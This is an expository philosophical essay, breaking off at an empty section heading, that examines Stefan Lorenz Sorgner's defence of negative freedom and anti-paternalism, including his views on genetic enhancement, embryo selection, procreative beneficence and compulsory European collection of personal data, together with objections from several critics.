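# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's liberal political philosophy: negative freedom and anti-paternalism

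## Sorgner's idea of freedom and his reasons for defending it

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner is a German philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome. He works on Friedrich Nietzsche and on transhumanism, a movement that advocates using technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. The most important books for his political philosophy are *On Transhumanism* (German 2016, English 2020) and *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (Bristol University Press, November 2021, often cited as 2022). The second book builds a system on the same ideas as the first, from the theory of knowledge to proposals for new European institutions. Sorgner defends liberal democracy and a wide freedom from coercion, including the freedom to change one's own body with technology. He opposes paternalism, which means overriding or directing a person's choices for that person's own good.

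Sorgner's transhumanism is modest. Nyholm (2021), in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, quotes a passage from the earlier book in which Sorgner praises anaesthetics, vaccinations and antibiotics, hopes for more such achievements, and calls this attitude "a weak form of transhumanism". A weak transhumanist thinks that technology can make good lives more likely, but does not promise a utopia or hold up a single ideal of the good life. Nyholm remarks that very many people who would never call themselves transhumanists could agree with this view. Sorgner also calls his position metahumanism, because he places it between transhumanism and critical posthumanism, a school of thought that attacks the picture of humans as separate from other beings and superior to them. The political norm he attaches to his hopes for technology is more contentious than the hopes.

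### What the freedom covers

Sorgner defends the norm of negative freedom, the absence of coercion or interference by other people, especially the state. Blackford (2023), in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, traces the concept back through Isaiah Berlin, who made it famous in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. For Berlin, a person is free in this sense to the degree that nobody interferes with what she does. He contrasted it with positive freedom, the freedom of being one's own master, which he distrusted because a government can claim to know what a citizen's "true self" wants and then force her to do it in the name of her own freedom.

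The concept of negative freedom does not determine how much of it people should have, or in which parts of life. Berlin thought the frontier between private life and public authority was a matter "of argument, indeed of haggling". John Stuart Mill had proposed drawing it by the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that coercion is justified only to prevent harm to others, not for a person's own good. Sorgner's formula in the *Cyborgs* book, as Blackford quotes it, belongs to this tradition. A person may choose what she wants to do if it does not harm another person and "does not violate the psychophysiology of another person".

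Sorgner uses "psychophysiology" to mean body and mind as a single thing, without an immaterial soul. In his view, each person has her own psychophysiological drives, or bodily and mental inclinations, and a good life follows them. These drives can be ordinary. The examples in Sorgner's *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, a set of replies to critics, are where one lives, what one eats and how one relaxes. Someone might do well to turn down a better-paid and more prestigious job because the climate, diet and pace of life that come with her present one suit her. He adds that it is hard to identify one's drives, because advertising and custom create wants that come to feel like one's own.

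That last point carries a risk, because it separates a person's central drives from wants that have come from outside, and Berlin worried about officials who make this very distinction. Sorgner guards against this by letting only the person herself make it, as a matter of truthfulness.

The second half of the formula could cover more acts than Mill's principle does, if one person can violate another's psychophysiology without harming her. Which acts it covers depends on what counts as harm and as violence, and Sorgner and Blackford disagree about that.

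Sorgner's general idea of freedom includes several particular freedoms. Morphological freedom is the right to choose and alter the form of one's own body, including by technology. Procreative freedom is the right to decide about having children, which he takes to include selecting embryos after in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing. Educational freedom is the right of parents to shape their children, which he takes to include modifying their genes. Few liberals would dispute that people may have children and bring them up. Sorgner extends these rights to embryo selection and genetic modification by analogy. He argues that choosing an embryo is like choosing a partner to have children with, and that changing a child's genes is like educating the child.

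### Why he is not a libertarian

Sorgner rejects the label of libertarianism, the view that the state should do little beyond protecting persons and property, though his wide idea of freedom may resemble it. In his replies he argues that freedom undermines itself when it is the only norm, because people also need a certain amount of equality and solidarity to realise it. As he puts it, "Without any money, you cannot be free." He wants a social-democratic liberal order with room for very different ways of living.

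In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, Sorgner (2026) contrasts his position with that of several named people, including the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel supports research into longer life and was an early backer of Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras run by a private American company. Sorgner also wants people to live more years in good health, but through universal public health insurance funded by revenue from citizens' digital data, a proposal that raises problems for an opponent of paternalism. He calls this version of transhumanism Euro-Transhumanism. The publisher's description of *Classical vs. Euro-Transhumanism* (Nutas, 2026), a volume of essays on the split, lists libertarian versus social democratic politics among the core disagreements.

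The remark about money fits badly with the definition of negative freedom, though. On Berlin's account, a penniless woman is free in the negative sense if nobody obstructs her. If she is not free, then Sorgner has added a second idea, having the means to act, without naming it. The more charitable reading is that people need equality and solidarity for freedom to be useful to them, but that neither is part of what "freedom" means. Even so, taxes are coercive, and his formula does not specify how much taxation equality and solidarity can justify.

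Sorgner treats the care of future generations similarly. He thinks individuals are free to act selfishly, without concern for people not yet born. But a state has an interest in continuing to exist and needs people to do so, so it ought to encourage births and look after the environment those people will live in. In his view, how to balance this against freedom depends on each nation's circumstances. This allows much more government than a libertarian would accept, and it is based on the interests of political institutions, which individual citizens need not share.

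### The argument for the norm

Why should anyone accept negative freedom as the central political norm? Put in order, Sorgner's reasoning runs like this:

1. The world is in permanent change. It contains no fixed facts for a philosophical judgement about the ultimate nature of things to match.
2. Every philosophical judgement is therefore an interpretation. It need not be false, but it can be, and no philosopher has yet established one as true.
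3. The same goes for judgements about the good life. People's drives also differ too much for any one account with definite content to suit everybody.
4. An institution that imposes one account makes some people live against their drives, and it has no special knowledge that would entitle it to do so.
5. Institutions should therefore leave people to live by their own ideas of the good, as long as they do not harm others.

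Sorgner calls the view about philosophical judgements alethic nihilism (from the Greek for truth) and the view about the good ethical nihilism. He counts both as achievements, although the names sound bleak. Ghiman (2022), in *What Society for Our Posthuman Future?*, quotes his definition of ethical nihilism: "no non-formal judgement of the good is plausible for all people". A non-formal judgement has specific content, such as the claim that knowledge or family life makes a life good. "Live in accordance with your own drives" is formal because it leaves the content open.

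Sorgner accepts that people agree on some things, and he insists that most want more years in good health. He treats this as an empirical finding about what people want, so it makes longer health a sensible aim for policy but leaves a minority free to prefer something else. He borrows two figures from Nietzsche to illustrate the difference: the "last human", who wants small pleasures and a long life, and the "higher human", who risks comfort for a goal that gives a whole life its meaning. Nietzsche despised the last human, but Sorgner wants a state in which both can live as they like.

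Sorgner's argument is weakest where it moves from a claim about knowledge, that nobody can prove an account of the good, to a norm, that institutions should not impose one. A dictator could accept that her ideal is unproven, point out that pluralism is unproven too, and go on imposing the ideal. Sorgner does not deny this. He holds that norms are fictions that human beings make, and that his own is no exception: "There is no epistemological or ontological superiority in the norm of negative freedom". He affirms it, tries to spread it, and is glad that many others affirm it too. He acknowledges that a norm prevails when enough people share it, or when enough powerful people do.

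This is the background to what he calls fictive autonomy. He regards autonomy, a person's standing as someone who decides about her own life, as a useful norm that people have made, not a fact about human nature. He likewise treats personhood as a fiction that is useful for keeping totalitarian and paternalistic structures away. In a passage of *On Transhumanism* that Nyholm quotes, Sorgner says the Third Reich and other dictatorships should have taught people where weakening the norm of autonomy can lead. His argument is therefore better read as having two parts. He first uses nihilism to reject any rival's claim to rule by superior knowledge, then appeals to history and to people's own wishes to recommend freedom to those who would rather not be ruled that way.

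Ghiman suspects that Sorgner's defence of freedom rests on an unstated belief that liberal democracy is the last stage of social development, so that any further change would be a step backwards. By Sorgner's own standard, that belief would itself be an interpretation. Ghiman sees no other way to explain why Sorgner would allow technology to intervene in human reproduction yet treats plans to redesign society as dangerous utopianism. The charge is supported by how little Sorgner writes about future societies in the *Cyborgs* book, but it fits less well with the 2026 essay, where he writes that he would adopt another value system if it demonstrably gave better answers. Ghiman argues more convincingly that dominant norms are not simply the ones people happen to share, because societies have many tools for keeping their ruling ideas in place. If power can make a norm dominant, its dominance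 is poor evidence that it suits the drives of the people who live under it.

Sorgner also defends his focus on the individual against relational ethics, the family of theories that start from people's ties to one another. He says such a theory must take into account that someone is a daughter, a friend and a sister. But if these relations matter morally, the bad conduct of those close to her will affect how others judge her. He argues that if a person's friends take illegal drugs, this should not affect what anyone thinks of her, since she is responsible only for what she has done. He concludes that relational ethics brings with it paternalistic or even totalitarian structures.

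The example is persuasive, but the conclusion goes too far. Blaming a woman for her friends' habits is unfair guilt by association, but it does not override her choices for her own good. To arrive at paternalism, Sorgner would need a further step, perhaps that a state which judges people by their company will soon start to supervise it. A relational theory also does not have to assign blame in this way. It can hold that a daughter owes her ageing father something that a stranger does not, without blaming her for his misdeeds.

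### Three objections

Nyholm objects that Sorgner seems to offer a false dichotomy between values in constant flux and Plato's eternal forms, and points to positions in between that recent moral philosophers have defended. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn hold that accepting a norm as valid for everyone means making a strong practical commitment, without claiming anything about what exists. Ronald Dworkin held that treating a value as objective means being ready to argue for it and defend it against sceptics. T. M. Scanlon thinks that ethics, like mathematics, has its own standards of reasoning and needs no strange entities to back them. Disagreement does not settle the matter either, because a person can say without contradiction that mutual care and the growth of knowledge are essential to a good life and that others think otherwise. Nyholm also asks why, if Sorgner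 can celebrate negative freedom as a substantive value, others may not celebrate their own values and treat them as generally valid.

Sorgner replies that Nyholm has misread what it means to affirm a norm. When Sorgner affirms a norm, he means that it appeals to him and that he works to make it dominant, without claiming that it is generally valid. He adds that negative freedom is not the only plausible norm, which becomes clear when dealing with global problems.

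This clears Sorgner of inconsistency, since he claims no privilege for freedom that he denies to other values, but it does not address the positions in between. An expressivist, for example, also describes norms as commitments with no special entities behind them, yet still says that a person who rejects a sound norm is mistaken. Sorgner gives no reason why he could not say the same. Because he does not, he can oppose a paternalist and campaign against her, but he cannot tell her that she is mistaken.

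Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, makes two objections to Sorgner's alethic nihilism. First, he argues that it defeats itself, because the claim that everything is always changing looks like a claim about how the world is. If that claim is true, there is at least one truth, and if it is not, it cannot support the nihilism. Nor does change rule out truth. For example, it can be true that Danaher wore a blue jumper yesterday and false that he is wearing one today. Second, he argues that the view weakens the motivation for transhumanism. If "a longer healthy life is good" is neither true nor false, someone who prefers a shorter one has an equal claim on everybody's attention, and it becomes hard to see why anyone should embrace transhumanism, or what the point was of writing a book in its favour.

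In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, Sorgner replies by limiting the doctrine to philosophical judgements about ultimate reality. It does not cover empirical, scientific or mathematical truths, so the jumper is no counterexample. The doctrine also applies to itself, as an interpretation that can be false, though this does not mean that it is false. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes permanent change, the first premise of the argument for freedom, one interpretation among others.

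Sorgner addresses motivation by explaining how people change their minds. He says many people act on inherited norms without noticing that the justifications for them are no longer plausible. A philosopher can show them this, and they can then revise their idea of a good life and live differently. He describes his work as taking a side in "a war over values" and is glad that so many people do not want religious and political leaders to treat them paternalistically. This explains well enough why he writes and why some readers respond, but it offers nothing to a reader who is content to be governed for her own good, which is the kind of reader Danaher was asking about.

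Sorgner also argues that claims to objective truth are dangerous because they require paternalistic structures and fierce violence against dissenters. History gives this plenty of support, but objectivism doesn't imply either. Danaher, for example, believes in objective ethical truths and also holds that individuals are generally the best authorities on how well their own lives are going. Someone who thinks it objectively wrong to coerce a competent adult for her own good has a firmer ground for resisting paternalism than someone who merely dislikes it. By 2026 Sorgner had moved some way towards this kind of defence himself, describing pluralism and liberal democracy as "the most plausible tools for enabling a flourishing life". An undecided reader can assess how well these tools work. But doing so requires some standard of flourishing that holds across many people, and Sorgner's ethical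 nihilism was supposed to do without such a standard, or at least without one that has any content.

The third objection comes from Rojas Cortés (2022), who writes from Chile and is otherwise sympathetic. In *Twisting Transhumanism*, he accepts the value of negative freedom but doubts that it is enough. He argues that Sorgner's idea of freedom presupposes a functioning democracy and people who have the minimum they need for a healthy life, conditions that much of Latin America lacks. He cites missing access to safe drinking water, insecure human rights, and a 2020 UNICEF estimate that two in three of the world's children and young people had no internet at home. A year of his own doctoral programme costs about eleven times the monthly minimum wage. For people without these basic conditions, a right to enhance oneself is empty. He asks what a cyborg (Sorgner's term for human beings, because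 upbringing and technology have always steered them) can do about this without the material means. He concludes that transhumanists must think about positive freedom, which he understands as autonomy and self-rule, and that the change will require social revolution and violence.

Rojas Cortés's diagnosis is stronger than the proposed remedy. Sorgner concedes that nobody is free without money, so he can hardly deny that water and schooling matter. But he can accept this without adopting the form of positive freedom that Berlin feared, because a government can provide clean water without claiming to know anyone's true self. A violent revolution would coerce the people whose freedom Sorgner wants to protect. Rojas Cortés does show that much of Sorgner's theory depends on conditions he mentions only in passing. In a rich welfare state these conditions can be taken for granted, but elsewhere most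 of the political work is creating them.

John Cabot University's *Prof. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's Philosophy of Transhumanism Through a Latin American Lens* announced a volume of eight Latin American responses to the *Cyborgs* book, published in May 2025. Rojas Cortés edited it and contributed an essay on freedom and agency, and Sorgner closed it with a reply, "Glocal Challenges of Euro-Transhumanism". In the 2026 essay Sorgner answers the charge of Eurocentrism in general terms, without naming Rojas Cortés. He says Europeans defend liberal values as part of their own identity, not as a truth that the rest of the world must accept. His example is young girls in Nigeria whose neighbours accuse them of witchcraft and burn them alive. He argues that a rescuer need not think her own values rest on better foundations. She has to act because protecting children from violence is so central to who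 she is, and otherwise she leaves people to live and think as they wish. For Sorgner, neo-colonialism begins only where a group believes it holds the ultimate truth and imposes it by force. This definition wrongly leaves out conquerors who have no such belief, and the harm principle seems to justify the rescue more than the rescuer's modesty about truth does.

These arguments are about imposing values, whereas Rojas Cortés was complaining about water, wages and schools. Sorgner comes closer to those concerns in his earlier replies, when he responds to Leo Igwe, who writes on transhumanism in Africa. He says that the present suffering of the poor has a moral claim on people that luxury spending does not, and that effective medicines should be available everywhere at a price patients can afford. He thinks offering patients a drug that works respects their freedom, because the person offering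 it tells them only what to take if they want to get well, whereas converting them to another religion would be paternalistic. He does not say who would pay for the medicines. The public insurance in his 2026 essay is a European scheme that would be funded by revenue from data about Europeans.

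## Bodies, reproduction and the limits of paternalism

Sorgner thinks a patient who is offered a medicine should be free to refuse it, even when other people regard the refusal as part of her illness. In the *Cyborgs* book he lists four desires that many would call insane: to die, to lose a healthy leg, to eat parts of one's own body, and to go without a cure for manic depression. As Blackford reports, Sorgner holds that anyone who dismisses such desires as insane treats the person paternalistically and "in a violent manner". He argues that anyone who does this refuses to recognise the wishes as the person's own and claims to know her interest better than she does. If a good life follows a person's own drives, nobody else can judge that one of those drives is a malfunction.

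For Sorgner, harm to other people remains the limit on freedom. Beranek (2022) illustrates this with two cases in *Transhumanism gets an upgrade*. On her reading, he would not condemn sex between a consenting adult brother and sister, and he would regard the taboo against it as paternalistic and violent. He would firmly reject the acts of a paedophile because they harm someone else.

### Who is competent to choose?

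Blackford agrees that it is paternalistic to claim to know another person's interest better than she does, but he doubts that this is always objectionable. Most people accept paternalism towards children and patients with severe dementia, who cannot make some of their own decisions. Only competent people have reason to resent it, and Blackford thinks the competence of someone with a persistent self-destructive impulse is at least open to question. He also counts the loss of a healthy leg as a kind of harm, because even someone satisfied with the result will find everyday life physically harder.

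BioEdge's *After all, what is really wrong with apotemnophilia?* describes people who want a limb removed because they feel that it is not part of them. It is not obvious what would make them incompetent, since they know that the limb is healthy and that they will be disabled without it. Blackford therefore turns to the philosopher Bernard Gert, who held that some serious mental disorders involve no false beliefs. On a view like Gert's, wanting to lose a limb is irrational without an adequate reason beyond the desire itself. Relief from long distress about one's body might be such a reason, and Blackford allows that someone might refuse treatment for manic depression because she is more creative in her manic phases.

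Sorgner's suspicion has some force here, because if a doctor infers incompetence from a wish alone, nobody with a very unusual wish can show that she is competent. A fairer test would assess how she decides: whether she understands the consequences, can weigh them, and still wants the same thing months later. Some people who want an amputation might pass, while someone who wants to die during a temporary episode of depression might not.

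Sorgner has his own grounds for accepting such a test. He says that people find it hard to identify their drives, and a wish that disappears with the episode is poor evidence of a deep one. He also accepts that competence matters for children, since he allows parents to use force to stop a child from hurting itself. But he does not say how impaired an adult's judgement must be before others may use force to protect her from herself.

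He cannot settle this by appealing to negative freedom because, as Blackford insists, the concept does not determine how far that freedom should extend. Someone who would permit the amputation and someone who would forbid it can both use Berlin's definition. The concept supports the patient's demand that the state leave her and a willing surgeon alone, but it does not oblige any surgeon to operate or any insurer to pay.

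Blackford also asks whether this means freedom only from legal punishment or from social disapproval too. Sorgner wants it "at the legal, social, and cultural levels", which explains why a verdict of insanity troubles him even when nobody acts on it.

### Editing genes and bringing up children

In these cases the person who chooses also lives with the result. Parents who modify or select an embryo choose for someone else, so Sorgner needs a further argument. He relies on two analogies.

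Sorgner (2015), in *The Future of Education*, compares genetic modification with upbringing. In both, parents make decisions about a child's development before the child can decide for itself. If they hold back, the child still does not choose. Its genes come from chance, and a child whom nobody brings up would be like Kaspar Hauser, the nineteenth-century German foundling who claimed to have grown up alone in a dark cell. Sorgner argues that parents usually love their children and can draw on experience, so their decisions tend to be better than chance or neglect. Anyone who approves of upbringing on these grounds should therefore approve of genetic modification too, if the methods are reliable.

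Sorgner argues against the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in 2001 attacked "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than the state make the genetic choices. Sorgner is willing to use the term, and in *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, an interview with Manzocco, he calls central aspects of liberal eugenics plausible and morally justified.

Habermas objects mainly that genetic changes are irreversible, whereas a person can later free herself from her upbringing. He concludes that a person whose parents designed her genes is no longer the sole author of her life. In his view, they have used her as an instrument, and she can't be their equal because they shaped her in a way that she can never shape them. He makes an exception for clear cases of therapy.

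Sorgner disputes both halves of the contrast between irreversible genetic changes and reversible upbringing. He recalls a deaf couple who chose a deaf sperm donor in order to have a deaf child. If they had caused the deafness by editing genes, an implant might still have let the child hear later, depending on the type of deafness. Researchers have silenced genes in mice with short pieces of RNA, and in 2007 surgeons in London gave gene therapy to a 23-year-old man with an inherited form of blindness, whose sight improved modestly. The effects of upbringing can be permanent. Hardly anyone can unlearn their mother tongue, and a strict religious education can indoctrinate a child for life. Sorgner adds that only 10 to 15 per cent of patients recover from obsessional neuroses, though recovery rates for a disorder are weak evidence about ordinary teaching.

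These examples refute the claim that genetic effects are always irreversible and educational ones never are, but they do not show that a typical edit would be as easy to undo as a typical lesson. An implant does not make up for the years in which a child could have heard speech, and silencing a gene in an adult leaves her with a body and brain that developed while the gene was active.

Children also have more say in their upbringing than in a genetic edit. Over the years of her upbringing, a child can argue, refuse to practise the piano and sometimes change her parents' minds, whereas an edit is complete before she can object. Sorgner anticipates the reply that a child decides which parts of her education to accept. He answers that this assumes a rational subject set apart from nature, which he finds implausible after Darwin. But the objection only requires that a child can refuse, and a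 twelve-year-old can do that even if she is entirely part of nature.

Sorgner answers Habermas's other points better. An unedited child did not choose her genes either, so parents who edit them change her starting conditions without necessarily leaving her fewer choices. Parents can have plans for a child and still love and respect her, just as an employer can make use of an employee without wronging him. Parents and young children are already unequal in power, but nobody concludes that they have unequal rights. Habermas also accepts that parents may act to give a child better health and a longer life, so it is hard for him to reject genetic changes with the same aims.

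The appeal to parental experience, however, is weaker for editing embryos than for raising children. Generations of parents have seen what strictness or neglect does to children, but they have learned nothing comparable about editing embryos. A mistake in an early embryo could affect cells throughout the body and pass to the child's own children, whereas parents who have chosen a bad school can usually find another. Sorgner makes reliability a condition. He wrote in 2015 that gene therapy on the germ line (changes that descendants inherit) did not yet work, so his conclusion was about a technique that parents might one day have.

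Even a perfectly safe technique would leave Sorgner with a political difficulty, because states make education compulsory. Balistreri (2021), in *Transhumanism According to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argues that the usual justification for compulsory education could also justify a state in encouraging genetic enhancement, or even requiring it. If education and genetic enhancement deserve the same moral evaluation, Sorgner has to explain why parents may refuse enhancement but not education. He reserves the word "enhancement" for choices that individuals and parents make, but this definition gives no reason why a government should not require the same procedure under another name.

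### Choosing a partner and choosing an embryo

Selection does not change the embryo's genes. After in vitro fertilisation, a couple can test several embryos and implant one. Sorgner (2014), in *Is there a "Moral Obligation to Create Children with the Best Chance..."?*, compares this with choosing a partner to have children with. A woman who chooses a father for her child also chooses the source of half its genes.

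Sorgner considers two differences between selecting an embryo and choosing a partner. The first is that people select embryos consciously but rarely choose a partner for particular genes. He replies that evolved preferences may guide both choices more than people like to admit. The second is that an embryo has one definite set of genes, whereas a partner offers only a range. He replies that genes can switch on and off, so even a chosen embryo has a range of possible adult lives.

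The likeness is real, and on one point selection is easier to defend than modification. A child who grows from the selected embryo cannot complain that her parents should have picked another, because then she would not exist. Whether she can later have a say and whether the choice can be reversed matter much less than they do with modification. The main risk is an inaccurate test prediction rather than harm to her from a procedure.

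But a liberal state stays out of people's choice of partner mainly because policing it would interfere in love and sex and override the wishes of two adults, not because of the choice's genetic effects. A rule about which tests a clinic may offer is far less intrusive. The analogy shows that influencing a child's genes is not enough to justify a ban, but it does not make every regulation of fertility clinics equivalent to regulating marriage.

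Choosing a partner also doesn't involve discarding embryos, which is the central problem for people who think an embryo has the moral status of an adult. For such disputes Sorgner proposes the rule *in dubio pro libertate*, "when in doubt, for freedom". When sizeable groups disagree, the law should take the more permissive side and let each group live by its own principles, provided that nobody interferes with the rights of others. Opponents of embryo selection believe that it interferes with the embryo's rights. The rule may still be the best one for a divided society, but it isn't neutral, because a permissive law treats the embryo as having no right that could stop the parents.

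### What parents owe to a future child

Balistreri does not oppose enhancement and, like Sorgner, rejects Habermas's objections to it. He argues that parents who edit genes for a child's welfare are not treating the child as an instrument. Genes give a person dispositions, and she can still decide which of them to cultivate. He also accepts that negative freedom is a central value, but he objects that Sorgner relies on it too heavily when the choice concerns somebody else. He considers it naive to assume that parental love and experience are enough.

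Balistreri argues that a responsible parent must consider the consequences for the child. A life full of torment can still be worth living, so "worth living" is too low a standard. Parents need not have the best possible child, but they should try to ensure a good chance of a good life where they have a choice. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes among others, that disability is a mere difference and that its disadvantages come from social prejudice. Some conditions bring pain or repeated invasive operations however welcoming a society is. He concludes that Sorgner, who values genetic technology so highly, ought to regard a parent's refusal to use it as at least morally debatable.

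In his replies to Balistreri, Sorgner discusses other matters, such as redesigning people for life in space. He agrees that needing less food and water could count as an enhancement there, since he has no single ideal of the good. He comes closest to addressing responsibility in his reply to Mirko Garasic, who had asked about life extension and the environment. He argues that future people cannot yet suffer and that nobody can harm a person who does not exist, so caring for them is a political task and not an individual duty.

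This reasoning is too quick, because an act can wrong someone who does not yet exist. A manufacturer who knowingly sells a defective cot is responsible when it injures a baby, even if the baby was conceived after the sale. Similarly, a reckless edit can harm the person who later lives with it. Battisti (2021), in *Affecting future individuals*, argues that editing the germ line can give people a greater moral obligation towards their offspring, and the harm principle gives Sorgner reason to agree.

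It helps him less with embryo selection. If parents knowingly choose an embryo that will have a painful life, their choice makes the child worse off only if her life is so bad that it would have been better never to be born. Balistreri can still call the choice irresponsible. Sorgner could accept this as a moral judgement without wanting a law to enforce it, but he is deeply suspicious of moral judgements about reproduction.

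### Procreative beneficence

That suspicion is clearest in his dispute with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who proposed the principle of procreative beneficence in 2001. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) hold that prospective parents have a significant moral reason to choose, among the children they could have, the one whose genes give it the best prospect of well-being.

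Blackford explains the principle with two embryos whose only known difference is that Embryo A has genes for the potential to develop high intelligence. Savulescu says the parents should choose A, meaning that others may try to persuade them but not coerce them. Expense, inconvenience or the parents' own welfare can outweigh the reason to choose A. Choosing B makes nobody worse off, because the child who grows from B would not otherwise have existed. The principle therefore supports moral criticism of a choice that harms nobody, which someone who accepts Mill's harm principle may well find suspicious.

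Sorgner prefers procreative autonomy, the principle that any option is morally permissible if the parents choose it autonomously. He doubts that anyone can say which possible child is best when they differ in several traits. He imagines one embryo that will have an excellent memory and probably be homosexual, another that will be strong and exceptionally healthy, and a third that will be very intelligent, long-lived and extremely aggressive. Parents seeking the best child could also never stop looking, since another round of fertilisation might always produce a better embryo. He also finds Savulescu inconsistent for claiming to be neutral between theories of the good life while listing memory and intelligence as advantages.

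His best example is a poor family in wartime who choose an embryo with a weaker memory, so that the child will remember less of what it goes through. He thinks the principle makes their choice wrong. But Savulescu and Kahane accept that the value of a trait depends on circumstances. Blackford quotes their example of nineteenth-century Russia, where good health exposed a man to 15 years of army service. If a weaker memory would give the child a better life, the family's choice is the right one under their principle. Sorgner replies that this would contradict Savulescu's praise of memory, but Savulescu can consistently say that a good memory usually helps and sometimes does not.

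Sorgner also uses the analogy with partners against Savulescu. He argues that if people must select the best embryo, they must also select the partner likely to give them the best child, and that this duty would be oppressive. Blackford replies that this does not obviously follow, because other considerations can outweigh Savulescu's principle, and love and attraction are among the usual reasons for choosing a partner.

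### Is a moral verdict violent?

Sorgner's most serious charge is that the principle is immoral because it "violently attacks human beings who disagree with it". Anyone who accepts the principle must say that parents who choose differently have acted wrongly, and Sorgner regards this judgment as a violent and paternalistic intrusion on the parents' idea of a good life.

Blackford replies that a principle offered for debate coerces nobody. Telling parents that they chose wrongly may be officious or insensitive, but it is not violence. Nor is it paternalism, because the criticism concerns the child's prospects and does not require the parents to do anything for their own good. Sorgner's objection would apply to any moral principle, since every moral principle implies that some people act wrongly.

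Blackford worries more about the political effects of stretching the word "violence". He cites the psychologist Nicholas Haslam, who in 2016 described "concept creep", the spread of words such as "abuse" and "trauma" to new and milder cases. Liberal societies treat violence as intolerable, so calling an opinion violent comes close to demanding its suppression. If the law may restrain people only to prevent harm or violence, broadening either word allows more restraint, so someone who wants wide freedom needs to define both narrowly.

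In his reply, Sorgner keeps the broad concept of violence but separates it from harm. He argues that any forceful pressure can be violent, including a parent's strictness or a moral verdict, but that it need not harm anyone directly or be immoral or illegal. An act can even be right when it is both violent and harmful, as when passengers stopped the shoe bomber from setting off his device. Sorgner still considers it violent to tell parents they have done wrong, but he denies wanting to censor Savulescu's principle or keep it out of teaching.

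This answers the suspicion of censorship but weakens his original argument. In his 2014 paper, Sorgner argued that the principle was immoral because it was violent. If violence can be moral, he needs a further reason why this particular violence is wrong. He also ended the paper by calling it immoral to defend an obligation to have the best child, which is itself a violent judgment of Savulescu by Sorgner's own definition.

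The reply also fails to give the law a usable boundary. Violence in the broad sense may be harmless and legal, so a state has to use harm instead to decide what to forbid. Yet Sorgner says that harm depends on culture and needs interpretation case by case, and he doubts that anyone can state general limits to free speech. The second half of his formula for freedom adds to the uncertainty by ruling out violations of another person's psychophysiology. If a harsh moral judgement counts as such a violation, nobody has a right to make one under his formula. Otherwise, he has to say what the clause forbids beyond harm.

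Sorgner could keep his broad idea of violence in ethics and adopt a narrow list of legal harms, such as injury, threats and fraud. Without such a list, a community that regards sex between consenting adult siblings as harmful could forbid it without violating his principles, although he wants to protect people from that kind of taboo.

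## Digital data and the case for compulsory collection

Sorgner would let a person refuse treatment for manic depression, but he wants a European public institution to collect everyone's personal digital data, including health data, with no right to opt out. Compulsory collection need not be paternalistic, because a state can compel people for the benefit of others, as it does when it taxes them. It is still coercive, and Sorgner defends it largely with claims about science and economics.

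Blackford reports that in the *Cyborgs* book, Sorgner expects an "internet panopticon", a system that links and permanently monitors all of a person's digital traces. (The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.) The data would cover where people are, what they do online and offline, and the changing state of their bodies. Sorgner thinks all countries will eventually adopt such a system, and he warns that it could bring totalitarian surveillance on an unprecedented scale. He wants Europe to build a democratic version.

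### The argument

Sorgner's case has six premises, most of them empirical:

1. Most people think that more years in good health make a good life likelier (empirical).
2. Research on ageing and disease needs comprehensive data about individuals (empirical).
3. China collects such data, and Europe will fall behind in science and wealth if it does not (an empirical claim and a forecast).
4. If people can opt out, the remaining data are too distorted to be useful (empirical).
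5. Since good health is so widely wanted, governments have a duty to provide universal health insurance, which is very expensive (a norm and an empirical claim).
6. A democratic public institution would use the data more in citizens' interests than private companies or an autocratic state would (a forecast).

He concludes that Europe should collect everyone's data through such an institution and spend the proceeds on public health insurance.

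Sorgner cites a 2016 survey of Americans by Donner and colleagues as evidence that people want a longer health span (the number of years a person lives in good health). He reports that as many as 80 per cent of respondents in such studies would want to live past 120 if they were still healthy. This supports the premise but does not show how much privacy those people would give up for the extra years.

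To explain why data is needed, Sorgner borrows the idea of "predictive maintenance" from engineering. Manufacturers use it to work out when a machine part will need replacing (Umbrello 2023, *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion in Sorgner's We Have Always Been Cyborgs*). Sorgner hopes that doctors with enough data on genes, habits and ageing could similarly act before a body fails. Blackford says he lacks the expertise to judge this and grants it for the sake of argument. More data would plausibly help, but it doesn't follow that data on every person is necessary.

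The claim about China is the weakest of the empirical premises. In a passage that Umbrello quotes, Sorgner predicts that Europe will have to buy data from China, that the European economy will be unable to compete, and that the Chinese will then visit Europe mainly for its history and its "fascinating culinary experiences". He offers some evidence in an Il Sole 24 Ore interview, *The alternative to the US and China on AI?*, where he says that China makes technology companies share data with the government and now publishes more peer-reviewed articles than the United States. But a country's output of articles also depends on how many scientists it has and how much it spends on them. The United States is also an awkward case for him, because he says that it too is pulling ahead of Europe, yet he describes its data as held by private companies rather than by a compulsory public scheme. The comparison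 suggests at most that restricting the use of data puts Europe at a disadvantage.

Sorgner told Il Sole 24 Ore that opting out leaves the data "fragmented and distorted" and so useless for crucial insights. This is a real problem, because if people with a stigmatised illness refuse more often than others, an algorithm will learn less about it. But its severity depends on how many people refuse and how they differ from those who stay, and researchers often learn a great deal from samples and volunteers. Sorgner's point is strongest for very rare diseases, where losing a few patients may mean losing most of the evidence.

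In another passage that Umbrello quotes, Sorgner concedes that a government that stored and used everyone's data might seem to be expropriating it. He replies that if the data helps to finance health insurance, it is "the payment for a service which is widely requested". Others have made similar arguments before. According to Eurozine's *a computer is all you need*, Tim Kelsey, a former data chief of Britain's National Health Service, suggested that patients should give access to their data in return for access to the service, and that nobody who uses a public service should be able to opt out of sharing.

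However, a payment that nobody may decline is a tax, and Sorgner compares the data to a public levy in the interview. Wide demand for health insurance can justify a tax politically, but it does not mean that the minority who would rather keep their data have consented to the exchange. Sorgner also does not estimate in his 2026 essay how much money the data would bring in. If the institution earned this money by giving companies access to the data, it would also have to stop the companies' staff from seeing the records.

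### The proposed institution

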